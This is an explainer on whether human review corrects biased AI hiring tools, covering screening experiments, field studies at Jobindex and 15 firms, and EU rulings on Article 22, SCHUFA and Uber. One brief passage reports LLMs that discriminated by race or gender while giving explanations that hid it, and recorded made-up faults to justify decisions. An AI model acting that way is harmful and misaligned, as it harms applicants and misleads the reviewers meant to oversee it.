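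Advice can also become a starting point for a reviewer's own judgement, an effect known as anchoring. Suppose a recruiter would have given a résumé 60 out of 100 on her own. If she first sees that the software gave it 85, she may adjust that score instead of scoring the résumé from scratch, taking off five points for a gap in employment and settling on 80.

People who share a decision with a system may feel less responsible for it and put in less effort. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, describes how people can start by delegating routine steps, then trust the system with part of the judgement, and eventually treat it as an "oracle". Time pressure makes these problems worse, since someone with one minute per résumé can't check much.

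People can also reject a system's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* attributes the underuse of advice partly to an egocentric bias, which leads people to give their own opinion more weight than it deserves. A reviewer may therefore ignore a biased tool without noticing its bias.

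### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked people in the United States to screen résumés with a simulated AI's help. Two of the team, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, had earlier used names to audit embedding models. After exclusions, the study had 1,526 decisions by 528 people.

Each participant read a job description and five résumés, then chose three candidates to interview within four minutes. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men with similar qualifications, which the researchers had checked by asking other people to rate their work histories. Names and membership of student or heritage organisations indicated race. The fifth candidate was unqualified for the job, and the AI never recommended them.

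Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to pick either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse. The researchers measured how often people chose two white candidates, which would be about half the time if race made no difference.

The experiment covered 16 occupations. Eight were high-status jobs paying $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as nurse practitioner, and eight were low-status jobs paying $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper. Participants made their first choice without AI. In the next three rounds, they saw ticks and crosses from an AI with no, moderate or severe racial bias, in random order. The researchers based the moderate level on how strongly three real embedding models preferred white candidates, and they also tested the same level of bias in the opposite direction. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group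 and neither from the other.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did, high-status jobs | How often people did, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
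| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, people showed no significant racial preference. When recommendations for high-status jobs were severely biased, people favoured the recommended group about 90 percent of the time, whichever group that was. With moderate bias, their selection rates did not differ significantly from the AI's. Wilson and colleagues say that people almost exactly replicated the bias, though the sample could have been too small to detect a gap of several points.

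The 90 percent figure overstates how often people gave way to the AI, because someone who ignored it would still agree with it about half the time. Let $b$ be the rate at which people would agree with the AI anyway, and $f$ the share of choices in which they simply copy it. The observed rate of agreement is then

$$f + (1-f)\,b$$

With an observed rate of 0.904 and $b = 0.493$, $f$ is about 0.81. Under this rough model, people copied the AI in about four out of five decisions and decided for themselves in the rest.

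The researchers dropped 345 of the 2,300 decisions, or 15 percent, because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, which suggested inattention. They dropped another 429 because of an error in how often the AI recommended candidates in the first wave of the study. The error did not affect decisions made without AI or with severely biased AI, so the most striking result does not depend on this correction.

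### Doubting the AI was not enough

After the screening, participants rated the quality and importance of the recommendations. Those who rated the quality as poor still followed the recommendations in some conditions. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, they were 44.6 percent less likely to favour white candidates than when they had no AI.

Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant, choices changed by only 4 percent on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, with white candidates recommended for high-status jobs and others for low-status jobs. When the bias was reversed, their choices changed by 49.3 percent. They may have missed the reversed bias because it was a less familiar kind of prejudice. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and people gave their ratings after they had chosen, so their choices may have partly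 shaped the ratings.

Experience offered no clear protection either. Neither previous hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring helped to predict people's choices.

Half of the participants took an implicit association test (IAT) before the screening and half took it afterwards. The test uses how quickly people sort words and pictures to measure whether they associate high status more readily with white people than with other groups. Many employers use such tests in unconscious bias training. According to the paper's summary, taking the test first can make people 13 percent more likely to select candidates who don't fit the stereotype for the job.

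That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because none of the comparisons between individual conditions was significant. The order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, but this effect did not depend significantly on what the AI recommended. The test may therefore have made people's choices less stereotypical in general without helping them resist the AI. Their scores on the test did not predict their decisions.

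### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

To get a measurable result, the researchers first had members of the public in both countries add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The same people received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. These people became the applicants. HR professionals had to pick those who would do the most sums, and bankers had to pick those who would repay the most.

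The researchers then trained two recommenders for each task. The fair one used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The discriminatory one also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third of them had no AI, a third had the fair recommender and a third had the discriminatory one. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and showed how each characteristic contributed to it. The researchers told them which kind of system they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

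Participants earned more if they chose well. An HR professional received the equivalent of about 17 cents for every sum that one of the chosen applicants got right. Those with the discriminatory recommender picked applicants who averaged 59.9 sums, but would have averaged 64.8 by following every recommendation. That difference was worth about 84 cents on typical earnings of €6. The recommenders had learned from the same pool of applicants, which may make their advice look better than it would be for new applicants. But the professionals did no better than random choice would have, so better judgment doesn't explain why they ignored recommendations.

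### Did the professionals follow the advice?

The Commission's own summaries seem to disagree about how often the professionals followed the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says they "largely ignored AI advice". The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says they were just as likely to follow advice from either system, which could suggest that they followed both readily.

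The paper supports both statements. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They were also no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Someone choosing at random would agree with the AI 50 percent of the time. Setting $b$ to 0.50 in the formula above gives an $f$ of only 0.10, compared with 0.81 in the Washington experiment. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

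The advice still had some influence. A higher grade made an applicant more likely to be chosen even after the researchers accounted for the applicant's characteristics.

The effect on discrimination was clearest for nationality. The discriminatory system made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the fair system did not remove German participants' preference for Germans.

The results for gender are harder to summarise. Participants without AI favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair system. According to the paper, the discriminatory system turned the preference for women into a bias against them. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious in places. It describes a smaller bias against men overall, and a bias against women among male participants. It also finds that the AI's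 grades for gender had only a marginal effect on choices.

Before choosing, participants rated how important each characteristic was to them, and only 17 percent called gender irrelevant. Those who said they preferred Italians or women were more likely to choose them, and this link was about equally strong in all three groups, with or without AI. A fair recommender therefore neither stopped people from acting on their preferences nor helped them discriminate more precisely.

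The professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed its recommendations than the others. So an employer may learn very little by asking recruiters how much they rely on a screening tool.

### What the professionals said

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. Most were positive about using AI to process data but less willing to let it guide decisions, especially important ones. They thought they were better than software at judging individual circumstances and doubted that it could assess an interview.

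They were less willing to challenge their employer, and tended to side with the company when fairness conflicted with its policy or profit. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. Such a reviewer might notice the bias and have the authority to correct it, but see no reason to.

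Participants also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions turned out. Recruiters rarely get such feedback about the candidates they reject, because they never see them do the job.

### Why the results differ

| | Washington | Joint Research Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 528 people from a US online panel | 1,411 HR and banking professionals |
| Pay | $8.65, whatever they chose | Depended on the applicant's result |
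| Applicants | Invented résumés, equal by design | Real people, described by six characteristics |
| Advice | Ticks and crosses | Grades, with the contribution of each characteristic |
| Warning about bias | None | Explicit |
| Measure of a bad choice | Racial preference that tracked the AI's | Fewer sums or a smaller repayment, and group preferences |
| Share of choices copied (rough estimate) | 81% | 10% |

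The two experiments differed in too many other ways to conclude that only professionals resist bias. The professionals stated their preferences before they saw any advice, which may have made them more likely to stick to those preferences. They could also take in six characteristics quickly, while the Washington participants had to read five résumés in four minutes. Careless clicking would also push the rate of agreement towards 50 percent. The Washington researchers removed many careless answers by dropping any choice of an unqualified candidate, but the pairs in the European experiment included no obviously wrong choice.

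Neither task was much like recruitment. HR professionals don't normally predict how fast someone can add from their age and income, and the Washington participants had no stake in whom they picked. Recruiters at work may also be free to ignore the tool. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a field study at the Danish job portal Jobindex, recruiters didn't have to engage with the AI's list of candidates.

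How much human review can correct a biased tool depends heavily on how often reviewers copy it. Suppose a tool would select 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70, and reviewers on their own would select 45 percent of each. If reviewers copy the tool in 81 percent of cases, the final ratio is 0.75. If they copy it in 10 percent, the ratio is 0.97. But in the second case the employer is paying for a tool that hardly affects its decisions, and the result is fair only because the reviewers would select both groups at the same rate on their own.

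### Was there any reason to disagree?

A critic could say that the Washington participants did nothing wrong. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so nobody passed over a better candidate by following the AI. A sensible person might use the recommendation to break a tie, assuming the AI had noticed something. The instructions may have encouraged this by saying that the researchers wanted to know which AI tools behave most like human decision makers.

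The objection is valid because the experiment does not show that people would reject a clearly stronger candidate on an AI's recommendation. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes earlier experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people accepted wrong suggestions even when they could have found the right answer alone, but those experiments did not involve choosing between job applicants.

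However, a biased tool can do much of its damage in close calls. For example, a recruiter might review 100 white and 100 Black applicants, with 30 clearly strong, 40 clearly weak and 30 close calls in each group. Suppose she judges every clear case correctly and follows the tool only on the close calls, where it recommends 24 of the white applicants and 6 of the Black applicants. She then advances 54 white and 36 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.67, even though nobody could call any single decision a mistake.

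The Washington participants also had little chance to spot the pattern, since they saw only three sets of recommendations and at least one of those was balanced. A recruiter sees many more and might notice that the tool keeps favouring one group, or might see a long run of sensible recommendations and stop checking, as the pilots did. The European participants had been told about the bias, but they were still no less likely to follow the discriminatory system than the fair one.

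### Warnings

Telling people that a tool is biased does not tell them which recommendations to reject. That may be one reason the European warning made so little difference. Participants who used the discriminatory system rated it no less fair than other participants rated the fair one.

Other warnings have had more effect. In the applicant-selection experiment mentioned earlier, participants who were told about errors the system could make checked more of the information, but those reminded that they were responsible for the decision did not. If diffused responsibility is part of the problem, a reminder on the screen may be too weak to solve it. Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed a bias on their own.

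Smith School of Business' *Why Humans and AI Assistants* instead suggests asking reviewers to decide first, or delaying the recommendation, so that it can't become their starting point. But recruiters would then have to read each application before seeing the tool's recommendation, which would lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

### Do written reasons help?

An LLM decision aid can give a paragraph of reasons with each recommendation. In theory, this lets a reviewer check the reasons and reject poor ones. Neither of the two main experiments tested this, but a later experiment came closer to doing so.

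In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals submitted to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social projects. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an LLM's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations were 19 percent more likely to agree with them, especially when the AI advised rejection. Adding written reasons made evaluators follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions.

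The journalist Heather Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that a newer version of the study is less favourable to explanations. The 2025 version found that evaluators did better with AI than without it, whether or not they saw reasons. In the newer version, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Evaluators who read reasons wrongly rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice. The researchers attribute these results to people accepting persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

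In hiring, people would rarely notice errors of this kind, and the reasons an LLM gives may help hide them. In the résumé audits, LLMs that changed a decision because of race or gender gave explanations that mentioned neither, and models that obeyed improper instructions recorded nonexistent faults to justify the result. A recruiter who reads such an explanation carefully could become more confident in a biased decision.

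The reasons a tool gives could also differ between groups. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with two invented applicants who have the same qualifications and are both rejected. The one with a white man's name gets considerate advice on what to improve, while the one with a Black woman's name gets one curt sentence. A bias audit would find no difference, because the decisions are the same. But a recruiter who can overrule the tool might reconsider only the first applicant.

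Reviewers' preferences won't necessarily steer vendors towards safer explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of tools for spotting fake reviews, people strongly preferred LLM-written explanations to highlighted words, and found them more satisfying and easier to understand. These ratings don't measure how many errors people caught, and the MIT Solve results suggest that explanations people rate more highly don't always help them catch more errors.

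An explanation can also avoid revealing the system's answer, so that readers don't anchor on it. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes explanations of this kind, designed to help people judge whether a text is AI-generated. A hiring tool could highlight the passages in a résumé that bear on each requirement and leave out the score. The recruiter would have to reach her own conclusion, although the tool would still select which passages she looked at.

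The MIT Solve evaluators were experienced and used a real LLM on real submissions, so their results are the best guide here to how professionals might respond to written reasons. But they judged projects rather than job applicants, and the study did not test for racial or gender bias. To settle the question for hiring, an experiment would need to give working recruiters an LLM's recommendations with a known bias, along with its reasons, and include applicants who are clearly better than the ones it recommends.

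## What recruiters do with recommendations at work

Participants in the two experiments on biased advice had no real vacancy to fill, so studies of working recruiters and managers are closer to practice. The results of those studies are mixed. At a Danish job portal, recruiters contacted a more balanced mix of men and women than the software would have chosen. At 15 firms that used a hiring test, employees left sooner if they were hired by managers who overruled the test more often.

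### Using or skipping the list at Jobindex

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, is also a recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy, usually 15 to 25 per job. In 2023 the company added a recommender that shows the recruiter a list of 100 candidates before the first search. Recruiters can skip the list, or pick people from it and then search for more. The recommender takes a job advert and a CV together and predicts how well they match; it is not a chat model. Jobindex trained it on candidates' responses to recruiters' earlier messages.

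In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates for these jobs, counting a person again for each new job. The researchers measured *conditional demographic parity*, which compares how often a decision favours each group within a defined pool of people:

$$\text{parity ratio} = \frac{P(\text{contacted} \mid \text{woman with an available CV})}{P(\text{contacted} \mid \text{man with an available CV})}$$

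This works like an impact ratio, except that women's rate is always on top, so the result can exceed 1.

| Who chose the candidates | Jobs | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| – people they picked from the list | | 0.791 |
| – people they found by searching afterwards | | 0.876 |

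The software never contacted anyone itself, so if a recruiter contacted 20 people for a job, the researchers counted the software's top 20 candidates as its selections.

The study's best evidence comes from the jobs where recruiters used the list. For those jobs, the ratio was 0.710 for the software's top picks and 0.854 for the recruiters' final choices. The recruiters chose a more balanced group from the list, and their own searches improved the balance further. The averages imply that roughly three-quarters of the people they contacted came from those searches.

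The evidence that using the list made recruiters fairer is weaker. Kaya and Bogers give the difference between using and not using it as 0.063, but their averages differ by only 0.041 (0.854 against 0.813). The larger figure matches the difference for people found in later searches. Recruiters also chose which jobs to use the list for, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. The software made a list for every job, so its results can be compared across the jobs where recruiters used the list and those where they didn't. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters used the list, which implies about 0.68 where they didn't. The choice of jobs could therefore explain much of the 0.041.

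The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, recruiters would contact more men even if they treated everyone fairly. But the job mix can't be the whole explanation, because recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men within 85 percent of the 87 job categories. The ratio was 0.73 in childcare, where women had most of the CVs, and 1.39 in executive management, where men had most of them.

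More balanced choices did not seem to make candidates less interested. Jobs with higher parity ratios drew very slightly more positive responses. But Jobindex, where Kaya works, doesn't know whom its clients hired, so the study cannot show whether the recruiters chose better workers than the software would have.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Employers that promise human review often assume that a person who can overrule a tool will improve on it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, tested this assumption at 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, like data entry or call centre work. An online test scored each applicant green, yellow or red, based on answers that had predicted success in the job. Managers saw the scores but could hire whom they liked.

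The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, and it lengthened the time new workers stayed by about 25 percent. This was valuable because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a worse colour than an applicant who went unhired. Let $Y_h$ and $R_h$ be the yellow and red applicants hired, and $G_u$ and $Y_u$ the green and yellow applicants not hired. Then

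$$\text{exception rate} = \frac{Y_h G_u + R_h\,(G_u + Y_u)}{\text{largest possible number of exceptions}}$$

Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. Two green applicants lose out to a yellow one, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellow applicants would have produced six, the maximum, so the exception rate is one-third. The average rate in the study was 22 percent.

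Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired at least as well as the rest. The test also helped less at locations where managers often overruled it. It lengthened workers' stays by about a quarter at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

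Managers passed over some applicants whom the firm hired in a later month. Among these, green applicants stayed 14 percent longer and yellow applicants 12 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed about 4 percent longer, but that estimate is imprecise. In the six firms with data on output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were choosing faster workers who left sooner.

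Nobody randomly assigned discretion to these managers. The records also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would be counted as making an exception. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. The researchers also caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks. Still, the study is strong evidence against treating frequent overrides as a sign of good oversight, because these managers had real authority and used it often, and on average their exceptions made retention worse.

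### Better tools and less attention

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and stop checking a tool that is usually right. Dell'Acqua explains this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with a model in which checking takes effort. A recruiter who checks an application always decides correctly, but she checks only if the tool leaves her in enough doubt. Suppose the effort is worthwhile to her only when she would otherwise have more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. She will check an applicant who has an 80 percent chance of being suitable. She will accept applicants with a 92 percent chance without checking, and be wrong about 8 percent of them. A more accurate tool leads her to check fewer applicants, so her decisions can get worse overall.

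To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to each judge 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters either no tool or one that was right about 75, 85 or more than 99 percent of the time, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, which were practice, but not on the other 32.

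| Tool's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | n/a | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85 percent tool spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 percent tool, and were no more accurate. Only the difference in time is clear, although HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". The small difference in correct decisions could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the 75 percent tool scored higher, by a margin of borderline statistical significance.

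The paper's title also suggests a larger loss of effort than the study found. Recruiters with the better, 85 percent tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool, while the weaker tool made recruiters work harder.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws almost the opposite lesson from the same figures. The better tool alone would have been right 85 percent of the time, but recruiters using it were right only 74 percent of the time, so their overrides did more harm than good. Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the recruiters' instructions differed so little and the result was barely statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear, because Dell'Acqua gave the better tool both a higher figure and a warmer description.

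Collins's advice suits a task with one correct answer that the tool predicts well. Employers usually want a reviewer to do more, such as notice that a criterion is unfair or that a tool has misread an unusual career, but the experiment tested neither of these skills.

### When the tool supplies new information

Recruiters may gain more from a tool that gives them information that isn't in the résumé. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,108 candidates for four technical jobs completed an interview with an LLM. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate to a recruiter who saw a report on the interview or to one who did not. All the recruiters saw the résumé and a score for how well it matched the job. A hiring manager who didn't know which group a candidate came from then interviewed everyone the recruiters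 shortlisted.

The manager passed 46 percent of the candidates shortlisted with the report and 29 percent of those shortlisted without it. The true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, which built the interviewer. The study did not measure how well the new employees did their jobs.

The recruiters usually did not open the video or transcript linked in the report, so the improvement didn't come from careful checking. They trusted the report, and in this case their trust seems to have been justified. In a sample of 60 interviews, an independent expert agreed with the AI 96 percent of the time on whether a candidate had shown any ability in a given skill. But a recruiter who never opens the transcript would have no way to notice if the reports became less reliable.

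### Control over a decision that AI has already shaped

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 people who recruit in the United States about their use of generative AI. Most said they alone made the hiring decisions and AI handled only minor tasks. But they also described using AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise the interviews they then judged. The researchers call AI an "invisible architect" of hiring.

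One recruitment director said his team did not use AI for "real decisions in hiring". The team had Google's Gemini turn conversations with hiring managers into interview questions and rubrics, which needed little further work. Once, nobody noticed that item seven of an AI-written rubric didn't belong there, so the team ranked candidates inappropriately. Another recruiter said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15 percent of candidates an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the bot did what she told it to.

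An employer that counts overrides would miss much of this influence. Suppose the insurer asks an LLM to draft a rubric for its claims jobs, and the draft awards ten points for experience with one software package. The recruiter scores every applicant herself, so she has no recommendation to override, but applicants who learned on a different package start ten points behind. An auditor looking for bias in the model's scores would also miss this, because the model didn't score anyone.

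Summaries can have a similar effect, because a recruiter can't weigh an answer that the summary leaves out. One interviewee, who adds AI summaries to the file for the hiring manager, said people very rarely go back to the transcript.

Many of the recruiters had little choice about using AI. Some employers set goals for its use, and other recruiters felt they needed it to cope with the flood of applications that AI had made easier to send. Several had stopped trusting polished résumés and went more by instinct or "culture fit", which could bring back biases they hoped AI would remove. A junior recruiter was trying to rely less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. AI sometimes helped recruiters question their own judgement. One had been reluctant to hire an applicant because a colleague knew her, but reconsidered after ChatGPT shortlisted her.

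Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people to find most of their interviewees, and spoke only to those who had used generative AI for hiring. The interviews show how AI can shape a decision without the recruiter noticing, but not how often it does or whether the hires were worse.

### Why human review helped in some cases

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. At Jobindex, human judgement improved the balance between men and women. The other studies measured how long workers stayed or how well they did on a test. Overriding a tool could improve gender balance but worsen these other outcomes, and none of the studies measured both the balance between groups and later performance at work.

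The workflows also differed, but nobody has varied their features one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each feature matters.

Jobindex hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender in its search results, so recruiters had fewer cues for favouring men. The recommender may have learned from choices that recruiters made before September 2021, when they could still see names and photos. If so, the recruiters were correcting a bias from when they knew more about candidates' gender. Kaya and Bogers also suggest that recruiters may have aimed for a diverse shortlist, but this would be hard with gender hidden. The effect of masking is unknown because there was no comparison group that saw names.

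Jobindex recruiters saw the list of recommended candidates before they searched, which risks anchoring, yet their later searches produced the most balanced group of candidates. Seeing a list first may do less harm when the recruiter then has to look for other people, and more when the AI has also written the criteria, because the recruiter then has no independent standard for judging its output. Surati and colleagues recommend asking recruiters to explain their own reasoning before they see the AI's output. Writing the rubric before opening the tool would be an easy way to do this.

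Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the parity ratio varied so much from month to month, though they did not test it. In a second experiment by Aka and colleagues, a single junior engineering job drew 34,493 applications. Thousands of these reached recruiters, who could not read them all and needed a shortcut. Recruiters with AI interview reports could concentrate on candidates who had passed the AI interview, while the others could rely on the résumé score. When recruiters have this many applications, the score they use as a shortcut largely determines who is selected.

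**Feedback.** The managers who overruled the hiring test generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which exceptions had been mistakes. Jobindex recruiters at least see whether candidates respond. Those who used the list contacted a better balance of people as the 27 months went on, although Jobindex never retrained the recommender. They may have learned where the list was weak, but the mix of CVs in the database may also have changed. An employer could give managers better feedback by showing them how long their exceptions stayed, compared with applicants they had passed over but the firm later hired.

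Jobindex recruiters could search the whole database and add candidates who weren't on the list, which may be the most important difference between Jobindex and most applicant screening. Because of this, the ratio for their choices reached 0.854. If they had only been able to approve or reject names on the list, it would probably have stayed close to 0.791, the ratio for the people they picked from it.

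Reviewers given a fixed list can choose only from the people on it. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, had crowd workers pick the four people in a given occupation from eight short biographies. When the occupation was teacher, workers found 53 percent of the teachers without help. With advice from a model that found 87 percent on its own, they found 74 percent. With another model that was almost as accurate, they found only 61 percent, because they followed it less. Some models reduced the gender bias in people's final choices, while others increased it. The researchers put equal numbers of men and women on every list, so bias could enter only through the workers' choices. A screening tool also determines who gets onto the list, and a recruiter can correct that only if she has the access and the time to read some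 of the applications it left out.

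## When law counts human review as real

A recruiter who sees only the applicants a tool has let through still formally makes the final decision. In New York, an employer can avoid a bias audit if it describes her role in the decision as large enough. European judges have examined such arrangements more closely. EU law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and companies accused of breaking this rule tend to answer that a person was involved.

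### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant reach a person, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

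An employer can try to avoid these rules by adding a person to the decision. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that many automated systems supplement human judgement and so appear to escape the Article 22 prohibition. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) calls it debatable how far Article 22 covers decisions that are largely, rather than solely, automated.

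A recruiter would need about 40 hours to read every application for an average position in the pymetrics data, but only 80 minutes to confirm each of the software's verdicts with a two-second click. On a literal reading of "solely", either might be enough human involvement for the decisions not to count as solely automated.

A similar rule in the EU's earlier data protection directive had so little effect that scholars called it a "dead letter". Two rulings in 2023 gave Article 22 more force.

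### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions, much as Workday now says employers do.

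The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

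The judges found the first condition met because they read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability that someone will repay. The second was met because software calculated the score. On the third, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was bad. They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, and is then prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies.

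The CJEU's judges worried that people would lose protection if only the bank's step counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring and the bank generally doesn't have the information to explain it. Since the court treated the score itself as a decision, having a loan officer sign off at the end does not take the scoring outside Article 22 if she draws strongly on the score.

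The same reasoning could reach a vendor that scores applicants for employers. But the ruling leaves open how to prove that an employer "draws strongly" on a score. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU relied on the German court's description to establish that lenders did so. Showing that a bad score nearly always led to refusal would also be much weaker evidence in hiring, because employers reject nearly everyone.

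Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 applications, a tool gives 400 of them a low score, and a recruiter interviews 30 people.

| How the recruiter chooses | Low scorers interviewed | Low scorers rejected | High scorers interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the score | 12 of 400 (3%) | 97% | 18 of 600 (3%) |
| Only from the high scorers | 0 of 400 (0%) | 100% | 30 of 600 (5%) |

In both situations, low scorers are rejected "in almost all cases", even though the score has no influence in the first. A court would have to compare the interview rates of high and low scorers, and then ask whether the recruiter would have preferred the high scorers without seeing the scores.

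The CJEU also stressed that the case involved three parties: the person, the scoring company and the lender. An employer that runs a language model itself both produces the score and makes the decision, so a dispute is more likely to be about what its own reviewers did, as the Uber case was.

### What Uber could not show

Between 2018 and 2020, Uber closed the accounts of four drivers it accused of fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the messages to three of them gave no details of the alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them.

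Uber replied that the software, which applied dozens of rules, only produced alerts. It said that members of a specialist risk team then investigated, that their protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output, and that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. Based on this description, the Amsterdam District Court found that people had been meaningfully involved, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

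The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on April 4, 2023, for three of the four drivers. It applied a standard similar to the one in guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the rulings, explains that these guidelines require human intervention to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

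Uber had described such a process but had not shown that it took place. The court found several things missing:

- Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decisions.
- It had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's conclusion that there was "insufficient evidence of actual human intervention".
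- There was no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond.
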